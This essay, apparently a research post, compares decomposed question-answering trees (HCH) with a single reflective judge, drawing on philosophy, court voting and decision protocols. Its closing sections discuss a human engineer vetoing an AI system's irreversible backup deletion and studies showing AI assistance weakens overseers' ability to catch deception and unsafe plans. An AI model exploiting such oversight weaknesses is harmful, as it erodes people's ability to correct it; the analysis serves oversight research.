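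Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, uses a watch to explain the difference between tracking something and defining it. A watch tracks the time and can get it wrong, so its owner has a reason to keep the battery charged. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a flat battery wouldn't matter. People who think the judge's endorsement makes things valuable usually want her to be calm and well informed. That is sensible if calm and information help her recognise value that exists without her endorsement. But if her endorsement creates the value, they need some other reason to prefer what she endorses in that state to what she would endorse when tired and ignorant. One reply is that even if colours depend on how things look to people, we can still insist on daylight and normal eyesight when we decide what colour something is.

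Christiano's texts don't fit any of these views neatly. After defining considered judgment, he asked whether its answers would be any good, which would make no sense if they were right by definition. He also noted that his considered judgment of Mars's exact weight would be inaccurate unless he had enough evidence to work it out. So on factual questions, he treated considered judgment as tracking the answer. He thought missing evidence might not matter for the question "What should I do?", because someone who lacks a fact can answer "an experiment", which would be right on any definition.

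The text on HCH comes closer to treating HCH as the definition of enlightened judgment. Christiano hoped that systems built to approximate HCH would agree with the person's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH", which makes HCH the standard for its own approximations. But in another version he called HCH a "model" of enlightened judgment, and a model can misrepresent what it models. The most natural reading is that enlightened judgment is the target and HCH is the best specification of it he had found. A disagreement between HCH and the reflective judge is then a reason to doubt the specification, though how strong a reason depends on how well the judge herself represents enlightened judgment. Anyone who prefers to treat HCH as the definition must first say which of its possible fixed points they mean.

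Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, fits the tracking view. A realist would want to know which method is more reliable. Suppose the tree is right about 80% of yes-or-no moral questions and the judge about 70%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 38 questions in every hundred, and the tree is right about 24 of those. If their errors overlap more, they disagree less often, but the tree is still right about ten more of the disputed questions than the judge is. However, a realist can't measure either percentage directly, because there is no agreed set of correct moral answers to check the verdicts against.

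Letting the reflective judge define the answer raises a different problem, because she could turn out in more than one way. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. A judge who has read the novel will say it opened her eyes, while one who hasn't may call it brainwashing. Requiring the judge to know everything doesn't clearly help, since her values might still depend on what she read first.

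She might also become very strange. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light and can't explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. This being warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about. Saying that his idealized self is right by definition doesn't help him decide, because he doesn't know whether this being is that self.

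### What the tree has in its favour

A tree records the reasons for its verdict. A critic of the transit plan can find the node that estimated construction costs, check the material read there, and ask for a new estimate. The judge may be able to say only that the plan seems wrong to her. *Hardwiring Hercules* (Cox, 2026) describes a similar debate among lawyers, in which critics of automated decisions often ask for transparency and defenders often reply that the human mind is a black box too.

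But people can cross-examine a judge. They can change one detail of the plan, ask whether she still objects, and repeat this until they understand what bothers her. A tree's record may run to a million steps, most of which nobody will read, and, as with obfuscated arguments, someone who reads a few of them may learn nothing about the mistake. The record is most useful when a critic already has some idea where to look.

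Dividing the question also limits halo effects, because a node who isn't told how a design looks can't let its appearance affect her estimate of the cost. Moods should also cancel out if the nodes are different people, but not in HCH, where all the copies start from the same state. If Hugh has just quarrelled with his brother, so has every copy, and consulting a million of them doesn't make the verdict calmer. A judge who thinks for years passes through many moods and may notice that she likes the plan only on cheerful days. Someone building a tree could gain the same advantage by using versions of Hugh recorded on different days.

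The tree can also use more information than any one mind can hold. The judge's defenders can reply that the copy at the top still sees only a few reports. This limit matters if someone has to understand how thousands of details fit together, but the judge probably couldn't do that either.

### What the judge has in hers

The judge can act on knowledge that she can't put into a report. This is a strong reason to trust her verdict where she has had the chance to learn from her mistakes. A chess player who has lost thousands of games has good reason to trust her sense that a position is dangerous. Nobody has had similar practice at choosing between populations of ten million. Even where experts get feedback, simple formulas often predict better than they do, so the judge's feeling of certainty isn't enough to overrule the conclusion assembled from local answers.

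She may also notice that two considerations change each other's importance. The tree's defenders can answer that this is a reason to consult her when designing the tree, not to let her overrule it. But she may notice the interaction only after the tree has produced a verdict, or be unable to describe it.

Her best argument is that an unacceptable conclusion can be evidence against the premises. G. E. Moore used this form of reasoning against scepticism. The sceptic starts from general principles about knowledge and concludes that nobody knows there is a pencil in front of them. Moore replied that he did know there was a pencil, and was more certain of this than of the principles, so at least one of the principles had to be false. A valid argument shows only that a person can't consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. It doesn't show whether she should accept the conclusion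 or give up a premise.

Probabilities show how much the reversal costs. If the premises guarantee a conclusion C, then C can be false only if at least one premise is, so

P(C is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + P(premise 2 is false) + …

Suppose the judge is 90% sure of each of two premises. Her doubt about C can then be at most 20%. If she is 95% sure that C is false, she has to become much less confident in the premises or in her rejection of C. In the argument with a hundred steps, each 99% certain, she can reject the conclusion outright without changing her mind about any step.

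The reversal therefore requires little doubt about any single premise when the argument is long and its premises can fail separately. It requires more doubt against Parfit's route from A to Z, which relies on the same three principles throughout. If the judge is 99% sure of each principle, she can be at most 3% sure that Z is no better than A. To reject Z confidently, she has to be much less sure of at least one of them.

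But anyone can defend a prejudice this way. A slave owner who learned that his own principles about liberty condemned slavery could reply that slavery was obviously permissible, so the principles must be wrong. His reasoning has the same form as Moore's, and he may feel just as certain. But his profits would make him feel certain whether or not slavery was permissible, so his certainty is poor evidence. The judge should therefore ask what else could explain her own reaction. Her reaction to Z, for example, might come from scope insensitivity. If she can't find an explanation that would hold even if she were wrong, she has a better case for rejecting the conclusion and going back through the tree to find which premise failed.

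### Revising each in the light of the other

*Reflective equilibrium* is the view that neither premises nor conclusions always have authority over the other. Nelson Goodman proposed it in the 1950s as an account of how people justify rules of logic. They amend a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. In 1971 John Rawls applied the method to justice and gave it its name.

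The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes Rawls's version of the method. A person starts with her considered judgments, those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that account for them, then revises the principles, the judgments or both until they agree. Even her firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, are only provisional fixed points. In *narrow* equilibrium she only removes inconsistencies from her existing views, while in *wide* equilibrium she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. Ideally she would consider every relevant principle and argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could.

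Philosophers usually apply the method to one person's principles and judgments, but it also applies to a tree and a judge. The local answers that lead to Z include general principles, while the judge's reaction to Z is a judgment about a case. She might drop the principle that adding people with good lives never makes things worse, or she might realize that she had been picturing miserable lives and accept Z. The tree can help her approach wide equilibrium by searching for rival principles and objections she would never have had time to find.

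Rawls would discard judgments that a person makes hesitantly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that the method doesn't need this filter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that supports their view, a man with far-right commitments feels some attraction to equality but has little confidence in it. Discarding his hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to improve his views. A tree that ignores low-confidence nodes could likewise lose a correct minority opinion.

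Whether the process ends depends on how one describes it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which a person has a fixed list of sentences, some of which imply others. She accepts some of them as commitments and chooses a few as the principles of a theory. The model scores each combination by

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

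Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the judge's commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when more of her initial commitments survive. She picks the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. No step lowers the score and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always ends.

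The process doesn't always reach the highest possible score. It did in 95% of 500 runs from random starting points, and in 88% of another 500 runs with different weights. Two outcomes can also be equally good. In one example, a person starts with five commitments. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, while a rival principle implies the last three and contradicts the second. She ends up with one principle and three of her original commitments, and a random choice decides which principle.

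A real person has less reason to expect her reflection to end, because she can think of a new argument or decide that simplicity matters less than she thought. Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether a view is justified because someone followed the right steps or because the final state is good by some independent standard. If following the steps is enough, a person who stops at a second-best equilibrium has nothing to correct. If the steps are only a means to a good final state, a method that reaches it more often would be better.

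The method also puts one person in charge of the revisions. Another encyclopedia article titled *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this person S and explains that, in each conflict, S revises whatever seems to S, on due consideration, less likely to be true. An elegant principle leads to revisions only if S finds it convincing. S therefore has the last word after considering the whole matter, which sounds like the role of the reflective judge. But the judge's first verdict gets no special protection, and she may end up agreeing with the tree about everything. If a tree made the revisions instead, the node with authority to reopen its answers would have the judge's role.

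### When each names itself

Suppose we use both the tree and the judge to decide whose verdict should count. The tree splits the question into accuracy, resistance to bias and openness to inspection. Trees come out ahead on two of the three, so the result favours the tree's verdict. The judge considers everything that trees leave out and decides that her own verdict should count. Using the tree and the judge again to decide who should settle this new disagreement will probably produce the same two answers.

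Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap." If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would probably approve of the brainwashing because of the values it gave him. Suppose that 95% of good procedures endorse themselves, and so do 90% of bad ones. Learning that a procedure endorses itself should then raise someone's confidence that it is good from 50% to about 51%, while learning that it doesn't should lower that confidence to 33%. Asking the judge and the tree which of them should have authority is therefore still useful. The judge might name the tree while the tree names itself, and then the two would agree. If each named the other, they would still disagree.

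Adding supervisors doesn't solve this. Carlsmith considers defining value as what he would want if ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, taking only steps that ten more copies would endorse after thinking about each one for a thousand years. He wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. A realist can stop when further checks no longer catch enough errors to be worth the effort. Someone who thinks the procedure defines the answer can't use this reason, because on their view there is no independent truth for the extra copies to get closer to. Any stopping point then seems arbitrary unless the answers stop changing.

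We could test both methods on questions with known answers and trust the more accurate one on the rest. Carlsmith discusses a similar proposal, to apply standards of reasoning that work in mathematics and physics to ethics. He asks why those standards should apply if there is no independent ethical truth. A realist can answer this more easily, but she still has to assume that a method that predicts job performance well is also good for comparing populations.

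Carlsmith thinks an idealized self has authority over a person only if that person chooses to grant it. On that view, the regress ends when somebody decides whom to trust, without proof that the decision is right. A realist can agree that the decision is unavoidable but hold that it may be mistaken. The tree and the judge are deadlocked because neither can prove its own reliability, but one may still be much more reliable than the other.

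### The right to decide

Being right about what is good for someone doesn't give a person the authority to choose for her. The tree's conclusion that the house buyer would be happier near the station may be correct, but she can still buy the house by the river, because the money is hers and she will have to live there.

Cox notes that objections to automated decisions often appeal to dignity and autonomy as well as bias, and that defenders often reply that the critics have shown only the need for a better decision. This reply works well against a complaint about bias, which a less biased procedure would remove. It works less well for autonomy, because a more accurate tree might select a better house, but the buyer still wouldn't have chosen it.

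The reflective judge has no automatic right to decide either. She is an imagined version of the buyer after sixty years of thought, while the actual buyer has had a month to think and needs somewhere to live. The actual buyer may take advice from this imagined self, just as Carlsmith may take advice from his galaxy-sized self about the puppies. She can also refuse the advice, even if refusing is a mistake.

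The transit plan is different because whoever chooses it decides for a whole city. An elected council has the right to choose because it was elected, and it would keep that right even if someone proved that the tree had found a better plan. The council also has to answer to people who don't share its assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry that a philosopher who reaches reflective equilibrium may have justified her view only to herself. In his later work, Rawls looked for political principles that people with different moral and religious outlooks could each accept for their own reasons.

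A tree may have an advantage here even if it is no more accurate than the judge. Residents of the East district can challenge a written claim about how many of them would use the new line, but they can do little to challenge a judge's feeling that design A is better. The judge could earn some of the same trust by listening to their objections and changing her mind when they were right.

People can also hand over the right to decide. Two companies that agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's ruling are usually bound by it even if she gets the facts wrong. If they agreed instead to accept the verdict of a tree of local answers, their agreement would bind them to it whether or not a reflective judge would have reached the same verdict.

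## What to do in practice when the verdicts disagree

Most people who have conflicting verdicts from a tree and a judge haven't agreed in advance which to follow, but they still have to act. They can start by treating the disagreement as information, since on a yes-or-no question it means that exactly one of the verdicts is wrong.

### How much a disagreement reveals

Suppose again that the tree answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the judge 70%. The correct answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and each method is equally accurate in both cases. The table compares independent errors with overlapping errors, where both methods are right on 65% of questions.

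| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Only the tree right | 24% | 15% |
| Only the judge right | 14% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Tree right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |
| Both right when they agree | 90% | 81% |

Shared errors favour the more accurate method, here the tree, when the two disagree. They reduce the number of questions that only the tree gets right and the number that only the judge gets right by the same amount. The tree's lead stays at ten questions in every hundred, but it makes up a larger part of a smaller number of disputes. If the judge were right only when the tree was also right, the tree would be right in every dispute. A judge who tends to make the same errors as the tree therefore has less claim to overrule it than an equally reliable judge who makes different ones, and her agreement is weaker evidence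 that the tree is right.

Someone who always follows the tree is right 80% of the time. If she could always tell which method had made the mistake, she would be right 94% of the time if the two methods' errors are independent and 85% if they overlap. Investigating disagreements instead of applying a fixed rule can therefore improve her accuracy by at most 14 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second.

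The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten plans of a certain kind is good, and the tree and the judge make independent errors, a plan that the tree approves and the judge rejects has about a 16% chance of being good, rather than 63%.

For moral questions, people rarely know any of these numbers. If they swap the two reliabilities by mistake, the same calculation gives the judge the 63%. Even a correct overall figure can mislead, because disagreements are probably concentrated in unusual questions, where either method may do much worse than average.

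### Voting on the issues or on the outcome

A court that faces the discursive dilemma can follow the majorities on the separate issues (*issue voting*) or the majority on the result (*outcome voting*). US Supreme Court justices normally vote on the outcome, as *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* explains.

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the choice decided whether a man sentenced to death got a new trial. Oreste Fulminante had told a fellow prisoner, who was a paid FBI informant, that he had killed his stepdaughter. The informant had offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth. The Supreme Court considered three questions: whether the confession was coerced, whether a conviction can stand despite the use of a coerced confession if the error was harmless, and whether the error was harmless here.

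| Justices | Coerced? | Can such a mistake be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no view | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | no, 5–4 |

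If every justice had voted solely on his or her own view of the three issues, the conviction would have stood. But the majorities on those issues required a new trial. Justice Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's view that it was, in order to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate". Since he thought that using the confession had done harm, he cast the deciding vote for a new trial.

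Such votes are rare. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, looked at more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred to the majority on an issue in this way. Only two justices had done so, both in a 1971 case. Rogers objected that a judge who votes against the result of her own reasoning makes the court's decisions look arbitrary. David Post and Steven Salop, by contrast, had argued that judges should always defer to the majority on each issue.

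Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, rejected both rules. They proposed that the judges discuss the conflict when it arises and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, considering, for example, how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent. Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, replied that the judges may also disagree about which method to use. His own proposal relies more on clear rules, for the same reason that it is better to choose a procedure for resolving conflicts between a tree and a judge before knowing which one it will favour.

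Neither way of voting is always more accurate, but they lead to different mistakes. In the contract case, if most judges accept both conditions for liability, each condition must have a majority. Issue voting therefore results in liability whenever outcome voting does, and in some other cases. With issue voting, judges miss fewer defendants who are liable but wrongly hold more defendants liable. If each of three judges is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently, they correctly find a liable defendant liable 61% of the time by issue voting and 49% by outcome voting. When only one condition holds, they wrongly find the defendant liable 17% of the time by issue voting and 11% by outcome voting.

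Outcome voting also takes more work in a tree than on a court. Judges on a court have all heard the whole case, so counting their votes both ways takes no extra work. In a tree, every voter on the outcome would first have to read everything, which the tree is meant to avoid. Outcome voting can also fail to produce a decision when there are more than two options. In a patent case in 2021, four justices favoured one remedy, four another and one a third. No remedy had a majority until three of them switched to one that didn't follow from their own view of the law.

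Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give another reason not to automatically trust the votes on the issues. An expert may be more confident in the result than her views on the listed issues justify. Issue voting discards that extra confidence, whether it comes from experience or prejudice.

Rich and Knowlton (2025) point out in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* that courts which publish separate opinions keep both the findings on the issues and the vote on the outcome, and that later courts can use both. People who build a tree can likewise record both the tree's verdict and the judge's, whichever one they follow. This won't help them choose between the verdicts today, but after a hundred decisions with known results, they could fill in a table like the one at the start of this section with real figures.

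### Rating the parts before judging the whole

A company board considering buying a competitor usually forms an overall impression during a long presentation. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes the Mediating Assessments Protocol instead. The board first lists a handful of key questions, such as whether the competitor has hidden liabilities and how good its managers are. The people investigating each question rate how strongly their evidence favours the purchase, ignoring the other questions and how much their own question matters to the decision. The board then reviews the ratings one at a time. Nobody may comment on the purchase as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless someone finds a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud. The members then discuss their overall judgment and vote.

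The protocol grew out of interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. He had them score six traits separately, and a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall rating had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. This is encouraging evidence for delaying the holistic verdict instead of abolishing it, though it comes from interviews with recruits, not from boards buying companies.

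In 2019 there was much less evidence for the full protocol. A venture capital firm that had adopted its main features reported that the new process saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions in several cases. But these were its own members' opinions, and Kahneman and colleagues expected that measuring any effect would take years.

If someone has already investigated each question, adding the ratings takes little extra work. The procedure limits halo effects and makes it harder for an exciting early fact to influence later judgments. It doesn't help if the list leaves out an important question. It also lets the board override good ratings for a bad reason, because Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights. They want to allow for interactions between the criteria, and they say executives reject mechanical rules. The studies of hiring and admissions suggest that this freedom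 may reduce accuracy somewhat. A board could still calculate a simple average and ask for an explanation whenever its vote differs sharply from that average.

The protocol works best for preventing careless disagreements, because a judge who has already seen the whole and disliked it can no longer delay forming an impression. At that point, using the protocol effectively requires a second judge who has heard nothing about the first one's reaction.

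### Tracing the conflict

When both verdicts already exist, people can look for the source of the disagreement. The judge examines the answers and evidence behind the tree's verdict, and people add her objection to the tree as a new question.

Suppose the tree recommends a house, but the buyer visits it and feels sure that she would be unhappy there. She reads the reports behind the recommendation and notices that the copy who rated the street as quiet went there on a Sunday morning. A new copy visits on a Friday night and finds a queue outside a club. The first copy had answered a slightly different question from the one that mattered. The buyer might also have found that no one had asked about noise, or that the rule had let a large garden make up for the noise. Each of these problems needs a different repair. Sometimes the buyer's own verdict is at fault, for example if the estate agent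 reminded her of a former boss, and a second visit with a different agent removes the feeling.

If people ask the buyer to justify her unease, she may give whatever reason is easiest to say, as the students did when they explained their taste in posters. A week of work on the tree could then go into refuting a reason that never moved her. Asking what would have to change for her to like the house seems safer, because she can answer by imagining the house without the club instead of building an argument.

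The buyer should also read what the copies observed before she reads what they concluded. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked factual claims with an AI system's help. People relied on the system too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence.

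Tracing takes more time than the other procedures, because someone has to search the tree and often commission new work. It can uncover a missing branch or a node that lacked context. It will probably miss a mistake that the judge and the nodes share, since that mistake creates no disagreement between them, and it may fail against an obfuscated argument.

It also makes the verdicts less independent. If the buyer gives in after reading the reports, her agreement is no reason to be more confident than the tree's 80%, although it may seem to justify the 90% that two independent verdicts would. Both sides should write down their answers before they exchange anything.

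### Letting either verdict stop an irreversible act

When people can't find the source of a conflict, they can agree to allow an irreversible act only if both the tree and the judge approve. With the reliabilities above, following the tree alone allows 80% of good acts and 20% of bad ones. Requiring the judge's approval too lowers these figures to 56% and 6% if the errors are independent, and to 65% and 15% if they overlap. In the overlapping case, the judge's veto blocks only a quarter of the bad acts that the tree would have allowed, and nearly a fifth of the good ones.

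Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and the tree approves an act that the judge rejects. If their errors are independent, stopping the act is better on average when the harm from a bad act would be more than 1.7 times (24/14) the benefit from a good one. If their errors overlap, the harm has to be more than three times the benefit. If 95% of proposals are good, these thresholds rise to about 33 and 57. A veto over routine purchases would not be worthwhile, but a veto over destroying the only copy of a hospital's records easily could be.

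The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If another buyer will take the house tomorrow, refusing it is as final as buying it, and a veto favours whichever option someone has labelled inaction. A veto is also weaker when earlier rejections are ignored. Suppose somebody keeps rewording a bad proposal and resubmitting it, and the methods judge each version afresh, with a 6% chance that both approve it. After twelve attempts, the proposal is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

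### An overseer who objects

Suppose an AI system that runs a company's computers proposes deleting an old set of backups. The proposal passes every separate check: nobody has opened the files for a year, no law requires the company to keep them, newer backups exist, and deleting the old ones would save money. The engineer who has to approve the deletion reads the whole proposal and thinks it is wrong, but can't say why.

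Since nobody can undo the deletion and waiting a week only takes up some storage, her objection should stop it for now. She can then look at the evidence and ask what would make the deletion acceptable. She finds that she wouldn't object if someone had tried restoring the newer backups. None of the checks covered this, so the company runs a trial. If the newer backups restore properly, she has a good reason to withdraw her objection. If they don't, the conclusion was a serious mistake even though every check was correct.

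How much weight such objections deserve depends on how often people catch mistakes that AI systems miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, in tasks such as detecting deception, spotting unsafe plans and checking facts. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%. Among questions that exactly one side got right, the model was right 55% of the time, so always siding with it would discard the people's correct answers on the other 45%.

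These studies compared people with AI models, not judges with trees, so the percentages don't apply directly here. But the studies can help in choosing who gives the second opinion. The errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60. A company that replaced the engineer with another AI model would probably get more agreement and fewer corrections.

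Helping the engineer can weaken the check she provides. Shi and colleagues gave some people three answers from the model to choose from, each with a short reason. They gave others a task that the model had split into subtasks, with its answers filled in where it was confident.

| | Choice of three answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
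| The same, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans recognized without help | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| The same, with help | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7% with the three answers and rising to 64.5% with the subtasks. An employer who looked only at those totals could miss the loss of useful objections. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't prove that the help caused the loss. But in one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. An engineer who began with a page of passed checks would also mostly review them instead of working through the problem.

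Automatic ways of choosing between the two answers have done little better. Jain and colleagues used the AI system's confidence to combine its ratings with people's, and the result was better than either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human raters. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

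A rule based on confidence would not have helped in the case of the backups, because it sends the engineer only the proposals the AI system is unsure about. Every check on the deletion passed easily, so she would never have seen it.
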